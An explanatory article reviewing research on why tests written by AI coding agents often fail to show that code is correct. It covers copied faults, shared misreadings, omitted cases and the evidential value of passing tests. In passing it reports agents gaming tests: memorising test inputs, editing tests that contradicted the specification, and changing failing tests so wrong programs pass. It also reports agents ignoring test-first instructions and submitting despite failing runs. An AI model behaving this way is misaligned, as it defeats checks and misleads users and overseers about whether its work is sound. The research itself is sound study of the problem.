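An unmet obligation is not a bug. Some functions never receive `null` in practice, so testing them with it would add little. The analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs, so the tests may have met more obligations than the figures suggest. Shi and colleagues derive the obligations from the code, so a requirement that the programmer forgot creates no obligation. If the library waived the fee for children but the programmer left out that rule, the tests could cover every line and branch, kill every mutant and meet every obligation while the program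 still charged children.

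## Why can a wrong program pass the tests delivered with it?

A wrong program passes its tests when no test uses an input that exposes the fault, or when the tests that use such an input expect the wrong result. The model may have copied that result from the code, or it may have based both the program and the tests on the same misreading of the task.

A wrong program can therefore pass its tests for three reasons: copying, shared misreading and omission. Sion and April also describe three, but in place of copying they list tests becoming a reward, which an agent can earn with a program that satisfies only those tests. They cite studies in which agents memorised test inputs or changed tests that contradicted the specification. They mention copying only as a way for a separate tester to pick up the builder's misreading. Copying is worth separating from misreading because it can happen when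 the model understood the request and only made a mistake in the code.

### Copying what the code does

Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a sorted list without changing the list it receives. A faulty version and a copied test might look like this:

```
def sort_scores(scores):
    scores.sort()
    return scores

def test_sort_scores():
    scores = [3, 1, 2]
    assert sort_scores(scores) == [1, 2, 3]
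    assert scores == [1, 2, 3]
```

The call `scores.sort()` rearranges the caller's list, which the request forbids. The last assertion should therefore expect `[3, 1, 2]`, but a model that gets its expected results by reading or running the function will write `[1, 2, 3]`. The test passes now and will fail once somebody fixes the function.

Hiding the code from the tester doesn't always keep the code's faults out of the tests. Liang and colleagues point out that if a model writes a function's documentation from faulty code, a tester who reads only the documentation can still copy the fault.

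Faulty code also affects how models judge existing tests. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models Java code from 24 projects and asked whether a given assertion was correct. They combined correct and faulty code with correct and wrong assertions. When the models could read the whole class, the results were:

| Model | Correct assertions accepted, correct code | Correct assertions accepted, faulty code | Wrong assertions rejected, correct code | Wrong assertions rejected, faulty code |
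|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |

All four models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. Copying would have this effect, since a correct assertion contradicts faulty code. But the models also rejected more of the wrong assertions, most of which probably contradicted both versions of the code. Faulty code may have made the models more likely to reject any assertion, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop is due to copying.

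Models draw on more than the code. On tests written by developers, replacing the names of tests and variables with labels like `test0` and `var0` lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1%. A name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` describes the intended behaviour, which a model can compare with the code.

The effect is clearer when models write the tests themselves. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models from 2023 and 2024 a description of each task, either alone or with a correct or wrong program. With the description alone, about 72% of the tests were correct. A correct program raised this only to 73.9%, while a wrong one lowered it to 47.1%. Out of 993 bugs from real projects, the models wrote at least one correct test for only 41. Their tests found 13.5% of those 41 bugs when the models saw the fixed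 code and 7.1% when they saw the faulty code.

In the same study, however, wrong programs misled the models less when the models had written those programs themselves, as is usual with bundled tests.

### From 25% to 14%

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) imitated that situation with newer models. They had models attempt each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench ten times and collected the wrong programs. They discarded any that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, they kept the program that failed the fewest tests.

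Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then wrote tests under two conditions. In the first, the conversation showed the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer, and the user asked for tests. In the second, a fresh conversation contained only the task description. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference program. The models found about 14% of the faults in the first condition and 25% in the second.

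This difference could come from sharing a conversation or from seeing the code, but a further comparison suggests that the code matters more. Even in fresh conversations, adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the description and keeping the code lowered it by only another 1.9 points on average. Deliberately vague descriptions of the MBPP tasks still led to better tests than a full description with the faulty code.

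Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests didn't close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the descriptions alone, but the smaller set found more faults. Line coverage was above 94% in almost every setting.

The best evidence for copying is that tests written from the description alone found more faults than the other tests, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less. The other tests must therefore have used inputs that triggered the faulty behaviour and expected the wrong results, although the team did not examine those expected results directly.

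The team chose faults that are hard to find, so the 14% and 25% are not typical rates. The study also left out correct programs, so it can't show whether tests written without the code raise more false alarms. Copying explains only part of the problem, since the tests missed three quarters of the faults even when the model wrote them without access to the code.

Telling an agent to write its tests first should prevent it from copying the code's behavior into them, if the agent complies. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, a programmer reports that agents have often written the code first despite such instructions. The programmer found a prompt that worked fairly well, but every session still had some lapses.

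### Tests that keep a fault in place

A copied test can do harm long after delivery. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this with 145 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before merging) from three large Python projects. They inserted small faults into the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect.

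Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the difference between the two. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed. The team ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on the faulty code and on the correct code:

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
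| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if the function raised that error.

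Much of this imbalance comes from the procedure. A test that reveals the fault fails on the faulty code, so the model keeps revising the test. The tests in the second row still failed after the last turn, and the tools that the team imitated would have discarded them. The table therefore shows what can happen when an agent treats every failing test as a broken test, but not how often the model would have copied the fault if it could have left a failing test alone.

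Charoosaei and colleagues also put each fault into later versions of the project, up to 49 pull requests later. By the end, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. Almost all the rest no longer did because somebody had rewritten the code that contained the fault. These figures are high partly because nobody in the simulation was looking for the faults.

A more informative measure is how often the developers' own tests contradicted the generated ones. A developer's test later exposed the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In the remaining cases, anyone who fixed the fault would see a test fail and have to work out whether the test or the fix was wrong.

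The faults were artificial, and the team found many of the ones that the tests revealed obvious and unrealistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. It had only the code and the difference to work from, while a coding agent would normally have the request too. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, however, having the request changed little once the model had seen the code.

### Misreading the request in the same way

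A tester who never sees the code can't copy from it, but may still misunderstand the problem as the programmer did. Suppose the request is for a function that reports whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius:

```
def fits(a, b, c, radius):
    return circumradius(a, b, c) <= radius

def test_flat_triangle():
    assert not fits((0, 0), (4, 0), (2, 1), 2.2)
```

Here `circumradius` computes the radius of the circle that passes through all three points, which is 2.5. The function therefore returns False for a radius of 2.2, and the test passes. But the correct answer is True, because a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) contains all three points. When a triangle is this flat, the smallest circle that contains it doesn't pass through all three corners. A tester who also assumed that it does could write this test without seeing the function.

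Few studies have directly measured how often programs and tests share such mistakes. The closest evidence comes from programs that people or models wrote independently of each other, using the same specification. A tester has to solve the problem for one input to write its expected result, so mistakes that programmers tend to share are likely to appear in tests too.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson used this kind of evidence to test *N-version programming*, in which several teams independently write the same program and the system takes a vote among the programs' outputs. The technique works best if the programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would then fail together on only one in a million.

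*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an earlier experiment and then repeats it. In the original, twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the Launch Interceptor Program, which decides from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometric calculations.

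The prediction comes from each program's own failure rate. If program i fails on a share p_i of the inputs, then for independent failures:

```
P(none fail)        = (1 - p_1) * (1 - p_2) * ... * (1 - p_N)
P(exactly one)      = sum over i of p_i * (product of 1 - p_j, for all j except i)
P(two or more fail) = 1 - P(none fail) - P(exactly one)
```

Multiplying the last line by a million gives the expected number of inputs on which at least two programs fail.

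Ron and colleagues kept the original specification and the same two stages of testing, but replaced the programmers with five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases.

On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap, because about 85 of the expected 115 come from one poor program that failed on 10,469 inputs and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

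The failures were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle, and many programs made the mistake in the example above. A Pascal version by Claude Sonnet 4.5 first checks that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter, then computes the circle through all three. Programs in all three languages and from several agents did the same.

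Two other conditions, which compare angles with a threshold, are ambiguous because the specification allows two ways of measuring the angle that are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers under its rule for comparing rounded numbers. For the circle, difficulty seems a better explanation than ambiguity.

CodeT relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing with each other, but these programs often did. Independent versions still helped when Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in the group had made, but when two of the three had the same circle mistake, the vote was wrong too. An independently written test should likewise catch mistakes made only in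 the program and miss those the test shares.

The experiment covers a single problem, which researchers have discussed for decades. One possible cause of the overlap, according to Ron and colleagues, is that the models learned from the same published solutions. Two programs may also share a mistake more often than a program and a test do. For example, a tester who sketches the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) may see without using a formula that they fit in the circle.

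### Leaving out the case that fails

The third route needs no wrong expected result. In this simplified payment service, `key` is a label that a customer's app sends with each payment, so that a second attempt after a lost connection doesn't charge the customer again:

```
def pay(self, session, key, amount):
    if (session.id, key) not in self.paid:
        self.charge(session.user, amount)
        self.paid.add((session.id, key))

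def test_retry_charges_once():
    session = service.login("ana")
    service.pay(session, "order-7", 50)
    service.pay(session, "order-7", 50)
    assert service.total_charged("ana") == 50
```

The specification says that a label belongs to the user, but the code ties it to the session. If Ana has to log in again before her second attempt, she pays twice. The test's expected result is right, but the faulty code still produces it because both payments in the test use the same session.

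The example is based on a fault in the study by Sion and April. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small services five times and wrote tests each time. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so the study has no wrong program that passed its own tests. Instead, Sion and April ran the model's tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one inserted fault.

The builder's tests caught an average of 85.1% of the faults over the five runs. They never caught the fault that ties payment labels to a session, or a similar one that affects a user's place in a long list. The builder's code handled both cases correctly every time, but its tests didn't cover them, so the tests would still have passed if a later programmer had broken either one.

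Omitting a case from the tests is probably more dangerous when the program is wrong from the start. A programmer who never thinks of a second login is likely to get that case wrong in the code and leave it out of the tests, so the tests would miss the fault. Sion and April's study can't show how often this happens, because their builder made no such mistakes.

### Does a separate tester break the link?

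In Sion and April's study, a second copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote tests in a fresh conversation. Its tests caught 95.4% of the 46 faults, while the builder's tests caught 85.1%. They did better on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. The gain came from two of the three services. On the third, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

Some of this gain came from letting the second copy read the code and see up to six small faults its tests had missed, after it had written its first tests from the specification. A version given only the specification and the class name caught 90.6%, which is still more than the builder's tests caught. However, 1.9% of its tests wrongly failed the reference program, compared with 0.6% of the builder's.

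Working from the specification alone also exposed unclear points. Sion and April had deliberately left some questions unanswered, such as whether an empty payment label is valid. The specification-only tester raised the question about empty labels in three of five runs, and the builder never raised it.

A fresh conversation can't remove mistakes that come from the model itself. Using a different model as the tester might, but the evidence is mixed. When Sion and April used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. It did worse than the second copy of Claude on 13 faults and better on none. But it used only about 70,000 tokens per service, against 126,000, and it may be less capable at this task. Because the study tested only one pair of models, its results can't separate the effect of using another company's model from the effect of using a less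 capable one.

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, changing the agent reduced the overlap only slightly. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of the pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of the pairs from different agents. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first stage failed. A tester based on Codex might therefore have caught the circle mistake, but the reason would have been that Codex got the geometry right, not that another company made it.

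Zietsman (2026) tried different reviewers on faults that require specialist knowledge. He took five Python functions, each with one planted fault that breaks a published rule in some industry. Four AI reviewers read each function five times without seeing the rule. The table shows how many of the five readings found the fault:

| Function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
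|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Day boundary in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the two reserve times, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude wrongly identified the swapped values as the official ones in all five readings for Zietsman, while Gemini found the fault every time. All four models missed the rule that a code for an external cause of injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis.

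These results are weak evidence. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the reviewer found the fault either every time or never, so the 100 readings hold little more information than 20 would. A single function separates Gemini from Claude and Codex, and a different choice of five functions could have reversed their order. Small hints also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-trading fault in all five readings when the code contained an unused import, but in only two after Zietsman removed it.

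The design also doesn't quite match the question, because the reviewers read code and wrote no tests. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so the four reviewers come from only three model families. Six other models had helped to design the functions, so the experiment doesn't compare a reviewer from the same model family as the code's author with one from outside it. Zietsman calls the results directional.

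One reviewer caught a broken rule in the fuel function that the other three missed. No reviewer knew the rule that the diagnosis function broke, so adding another model from the same panel would not have helped. A test for that rule would have to come from someone who had read the coding guidelines.

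## What does a passing test suite certify about a program?

When a test suite passes, the program has produced the asserted results for the suite's inputs in the environment where the suite ran. For the earlier rounding request, a program that returns 1 for anything below 1.5 and 2 for everything else would pass a suite that checks only 1.2 and 1.8. The pass doesn't show what the program does with 2.5 or 40, and it can't show whether the expected results were right. The same test may also give a different result under another operating system or Python version.

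Any conclusion about the program beyond the test results needs an extra assumption. If the test inputs are treated as a random sample of the program's future use, passing limits how often the program can plausibly fail. Comparing how often correct and wrong programs pass such suites instead gives a probability that the program is correct.

### What 300 passes in a row would show

Let p be the program's *failure rate*, the share of inputs in real use for which it gives a wrong result. A random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the failure rate at which a run of n passes would happen only 5% of the time:

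```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n
```

| Random inputs, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% describes the method, not this particular program. A program with a failure rate above 1% will handle all 300 random inputs correctly less than 5% of the time.

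The limit also depends on how people use the program. If the inputs are prices in euros and cents, with all cent values equally common, `round` is wrong for about one price in 200, because it mishandles only 0.50, 2.50, 4.50 and so on. It would pass 300 random prices about 22% of the time. If the inputs come in steps of a half, it is wrong about a quarter of the time, and passing 300 random inputs would be practically impossible.

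Researchers can sometimes meet these conditions. In the repeat of the N-version experiment, 27 programs made no errors on a million random inputs, which puts each one's failure rate below about three in a million for inputs of that kind. Bundled tests usually break several of the conditions at once:

- The model chooses the inputs. A few typical values are not a random sample of real use, and five similar inputs may provide little more evidence than one.
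- The expected results may be wrong. If the tests share the program's mistake, the program passes however many inputs they use.
- The program may depend on the tests. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass has fitted the code to those inputs. Selection has a similar effect. If a model writes 100 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about five of them will pass 300 random tests, and a system that delivers one of those five will still deliver a program with a 1% failure rate.

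Chosen inputs can be much better than random ones at exposing errors, as 2.5 is with `round`. But the formula applies only to inputs drawn at random, so it gives no limit on the failure rate of a program that passes a test with a chosen input.

A low failure rate may not be enough either. If a payment service charges a customer twice on one payment in 10,000, it will pass a test of 300 random payments 97% of the time.

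### How much a pass should change the odds

The other approach uses Bayes' rule. It is easiest to write with odds, which are the probability that the program is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

```
odds after a pass = odds before * P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)
```

Suppose 70 of 100 programs are correct, and 90% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones pass a given kind of test suite. On average, 63 correct programs and 13.5 wrong ones pass, so the probability that a passing program is correct is 82%, up from 70%. Passing doubles the odds of correctness, from 70:30 to 63:13.5, because correct programs are twice as likely to pass as wrong ones. Of the 23.5 programs that fail, 7 are correct, or about 30%.

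If the ratio is 1, a pass doesn't change the probability that the program is correct. This happens when an agent delivers a program only after editing the code and tests until everything passes, because the user then sees a pass whether the program is right or wrong. The testing may still have improved the agent's programs. If it raised the share that are correct from 60% to 70%, the user should start with a probability of 70%, but the pass is no reason to trust this program more than the agent's others.

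### Suites that reject correct programs

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured both rates for tests that models wrote from a specification alone. Their benchmark takes its requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. For one request per project, each of four models wrote eight test suites. The researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct program and on any wrong programs that the same model had written for that request. The table also shows what a pass would do to a starting probability of 70%:

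| Model | Suites that pass the correct program | Suites that pass wrong programs | Ratio | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 16.5% | 2.6 | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 1.1 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 87.0% | 0.64 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 49.2% | 0.61 | 59% |

A ratio below 1 would mean that a passing program is less likely to be correct than an untested one. The data are too thin to support such a strange result. The first rate covers all the projects, while the second covers only those where the model had written a wrong program, between 7 and 20 per model. Those projects may be unusual, and the suites might pass the correct program more or less often on them than on the rest.

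The intervals are also wide. Combining the extremes of the two 95% intervals gives a ratio of 0.3 to 1.7 for GPT-5.6, 0.5 to 5.8 for Kimi K3, and 1.1 to 20 for GLM-5.2.

The first rate is more reliable. Depending on the model, 44% to 70% of the suites did not pass a correct program. This may be partly because 11% to 24% of the suites couldn't run.

Another experiment in the same study avoids the mismatch between projects. Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 pairs of programs. In each pair, the same model had written one correct and one wrong program for the same request. Ten models then reviewed the programs one at a time and could write and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but its tests passed the correct program and failed the wrong one in only 12.8% of pairs. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figure was 1.8%.

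### What agents' own test runs predict

The main part of the BOBA study follows agents that work without supervision. They work through 280 chains, each made up of 20 requests from one project's history. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check its work on every request, but the agent never learns the results. On average, the ten models finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing.

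The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run. The odds of correctness were therefore about 10.6 to 1 overall and 11.0 to 1 after a passing run, a ratio of about 1.04. About 59% of the wrong submissions followed a passing run, which implies that about 61% of the correct ones did too.

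These runs include the project's existing tests as well as tests and quick scripts the agent wrote, so they measure the agents' checking as a whole. Some agents also submitted despite a failure. In at least 43 of a separate sample of 300 wrong submissions, the last mention of a test in the agent's own output showed it failing, and the same test later failed in grading.

One request for cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, called for three decorators (short labels that turn a function into a command). Two of the three had to register a command when used alone, and GPT-5.6 wrote them that way. The next request, handled in a new conversation, called for decorators that could be stacked on one function. GPT-5.6 concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and changed the two decorators so that they no longer registered anything when used alone. It reported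 that all 41 application tests passed. The hidden test for stacking also passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request now failed.

GPT-5.6's report was accurate, but none of the tests it ran checked a decorator used alone. The mistake is understandable, since the second request didn't mention that case. Across all the models, only 12 of 24 attempts handled it correctly.

A mistake like this also makes later work harder. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta compared how often the same follow-up requests failed on code with an undetected mistake and on the developers' own code. The failure rates were 22% to 29% on the code with the mistake and 6% to 14% on the developers' code, although for Fable 5 the difference could be due to chance.

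### The same test result after a good or bad start

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied larger changes. Each of its 73 tasks develops one software feature over 2 to 10 stages, with 263 stages in total across Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The median stage changes 426 lines of source code in the developers' version. Ten agents each worked through every task in one continuous session, again without learning the hidden results.

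For the FeatureArc stages, a pass on the agent's own tests was only slightly better than no information. Of the stages that ended with a passing run, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of those that ended with a failing run. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for a pass, close to the BOBA result. However, 53% of programs were correct after a pass in FeatureArc and 92% in BOBA, because the FeatureArc stages were much harder. An agent's success rate on similar tasks is therefore more informative than a pass on its own tests.

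The history of a task has the same effect. Among stages that ended with passing self-tests, 71.3% were correct when they followed a stage that had passed its hidden checks, but only 24.5% were correct when they followed one that had failed. The success rates for all stages, whatever the self-tests showed, were 70.2% and 22.6%. Passing self-tests therefore raised the success rate by only one or two percentage points in either case, and most of the difference between the cases came from the code the agent was building on. Wang and colleagues found that in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed it.

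Agents may also write stricter tests for harder stages, which would make passing tests look less useful than they are. Wang and colleagues therefore compared different agents on the same stage of the same task. In the 161 groups where some agents ended with passing tests and others with failing ones, the average success rate was 52.9% after a pass and 47.9% after a failure. Differences in ability between the agents could explain part of this gap. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, the rates without controlling for stage were nearly identical, at 68.6% and 68.1%.

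Failing tests may predict so little because some failures are unrelated to the change. Agents gave this explanation for 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, but they had first run the same test on the original code, to see whether it already failed, in only 23 of those 321.

The checks' coverage mattered more than whether they passed. In a similar comparison within stages, agents whose checks exercised every acceptance criterion succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for agents whose checks exercised only some. But in 239 stages, the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent had started from sound code, checked every criterion and seen its own tests pass. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54% of these failures, and a missed case or an incomplete program for 24%.

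Three language models labelled what the agents had checked and how their last test run ended. A researcher who labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers agreed with them about 90% of the time on each label.

### Tests written with the program in view

Tests can provide stronger evidence when a separate agent concentrates on one requirement. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. For each task, an agent received one requirement, the project and a program that might or might not satisfy the requirement, then wrote inputs and checks meant to accept every correct program and reject every wrong one.

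Claude Opus 5 created each wrong program by inserting one violation, and the researchers kept only those that still passed the project's original test suite. That suite therefore gives the same result for the correct program and the wrong one in all 291 tasks.

When the agents were given a correct program, their tests missed the violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected at least one program that met the requirement on 15% to 27%. No agent avoided both mistakes on more than 63% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the checks. For three of the four agents, the tests still missed most of the previously undetected violations even with inputs known to expose them.

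A bundled test is usually written with its own program in view, so the relevant comparison is between a correct program that faces tests written from it and a wrong program that faces tests written from that wrong program. Zhong and colleagues ran both versions on 100 tasks, and their results give this ratio directly:

| Agent's model | Correct program not rejected | Wrong program not rejected | Ratio | 70% becomes |
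|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 22% | 4.4 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 33% | 2.6 | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 56% | 1.8 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 67% | 1.4 | 77% |

These ratios are better than those from BOBA and FeatureArc, and both rates come from the same tasks. The ratios also depend on how an agent reacts when the program it was given fails its tests. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually decided that the tests were wrong and changed them, which is why so many wrong programs passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually decided that the program was wrong. They caught more violations, but when they wrote tests from a wrong program, the correct program also failed those tests on 29% and 41% of the tasks, respectively.

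GPT-5.6 is near the bottom of the BOBA table and at the top of this one. In BOBA, it had to write tests for a whole request without seeing any program, so a correct program could easily fail the tests because the model had guessed a detail differently. Here it had one requirement and a working program to call.

The table probably overstates what a user can expect from ordinary bundled tests. The agents had not written the programs, and their only job was to test them against the specification. An agent testing its own code has more incentive to change a failing test, because doing so can let it finish the task.

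### When the hidden tests are wrong

Most of these rates depend on hidden tests, which can reject correct programs, as in the earlier Django examples. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

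In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The official tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. A task for the mathematics library SymPy described one fault in a function, but its tests covered three.

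OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

Hidden tests can also accept wrong programs. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. One of the most common problems is that the tests cover too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. AI agents supervised by humans found this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and human engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4%. Because these percentages count tasks rather than accepted solutions, they don't show how many "solved" issues are actually unsolved. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro after the first audit and withdrew that recommendation after the second.

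FeatureArc directly counts solutions that pass one set of hidden tests but fail a broader one. Of the 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for their last stage, 69 (25%) failed the tests for the whole feature. A benchmark that tested only the last stage would have counted all 273 as successes.

Errors in hidden tests can make bundled tests look less informative than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct, and the bundled tests pass 54 of the correct programs (90%) and 18 of the 40 wrong ones (45%). Correct programs are then twice as likely to pass as wrong ones. Now suppose the hidden tests wrongly reject ten of the correct programs, nine of which passed their bundled tests. Researchers would count 50 correct programs, 45 of which passed (90%), and 50 wrong programs, 27 of which passed (54%), so correct programs would appear only about 1.7 times as likely to pass.

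This effect is too small to explain the BOBA result. Language models examined 4,787 failures there and attributed 795 of them, about 17%, to the hidden tests. If the same share of the submissions counted as wrong were correct, the ratio for a passing run would rise only from about 1.04 to 1.05. No person checked those judgments, but the true share would have to be far higher to raise the ratio much.

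Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in 60 of the FeatureArc stages where the agent's tests had passed and the hidden tests had failed. One of the researchers traced the first failed expectation in each stage to its source. The expectation was stated in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14. The agent therefore had a way to know all 60 requirements.

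## Do tests help people judge generated code?

In BOBA and FeatureArc, agents' own tests passed almost as often before wrong submissions as before correct ones, so a passing run should barely change a reviewer's confidence in the code. The closest experiments don't show whether people respond this way, because they give participants other kinds of help. Some ask people to approve or reject proposed tests, which shows whether they can recognise the behaviour they want in an example. Others display a program's values as it runs, which shows whether people notice a fault once it is visible. Users of coding agents mostly get finished code with tests that already pass, and only an experiment with such tests can show whether a pass reassures people more than it should.

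### How TiCoder chooses its questions

TiCoder asks the user to approve tests in order to narrow down a set of candidate programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A model writes candidate programs and tests from the user's request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that best splits the programs.
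4. The user answers that the expected result is right, that it is wrong, or that the program doesn't need to handle this input.
5. TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer and returns to step 3 with the rest.

After a set number of questions, the user receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs. In one version, a user who rejects a test also supplies the correct result.

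TiCoder picks the test with the highest score:

```
score = min(P, F) / max(P, F)
```

Here `P` is the number of remaining programs that pass the test and `F` is the number that give a different result. Programs that crash count towards neither. An even split scores 1, and either answer then removes half of the programs. A test that every program passes scores 0, because approving it would remove no programs.

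In the paper's main example, the user wants a function that returns True if a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Program C is correct. Program B also accepts more than two runs, and program A accepts both that and a capital letter at the start. With inputs chosen to match the paper's description, the results are:

| Proposed test | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
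|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Aa_bb` → True | pass | fail | fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb_cc` → True | pass | pass | fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb` → True | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

The first two tests tie. If TiCoder shows the user `aa_bb_cc` first, the user says that True is wrong, which removes both A and B. If it shows `Aa_bb` first, the answer removes only A. The `aa_bb_cc` test then splits B and C evenly, so it scores 1 and comes next.

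Two of the three tests expect the wrong result, and program A passes all three, so a selector that counted passed tests would choose A. TiCoder can use wrong tests as well as correct ones, because when the user rejects a wrong test, TiCoder removes the programs that make the same mistake. CodeT and B4 lack this protection against shared mistakes, though TiCoder provides it only if the user knows the right answer.

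The score can also favour a useless question. For a function that counts zeros in a list, one generated test used an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 gave the expected result, 11 gave another result and 61 crashed. This test had the highest score, 8/11 or 0.73. But the reference program also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was that the input doesn't matter, and TiCoder could not remove any programs.

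### Fifteen programmers and three assistants

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method with 15 programmers from industry and academia. Each completed three short Python tasks, with a different assistant and up to 15 minutes for each task. Every task had one correct candidate program and four faulty ones from GPT-3.5. Participants could run the code and had to say which program, if any, was correct.

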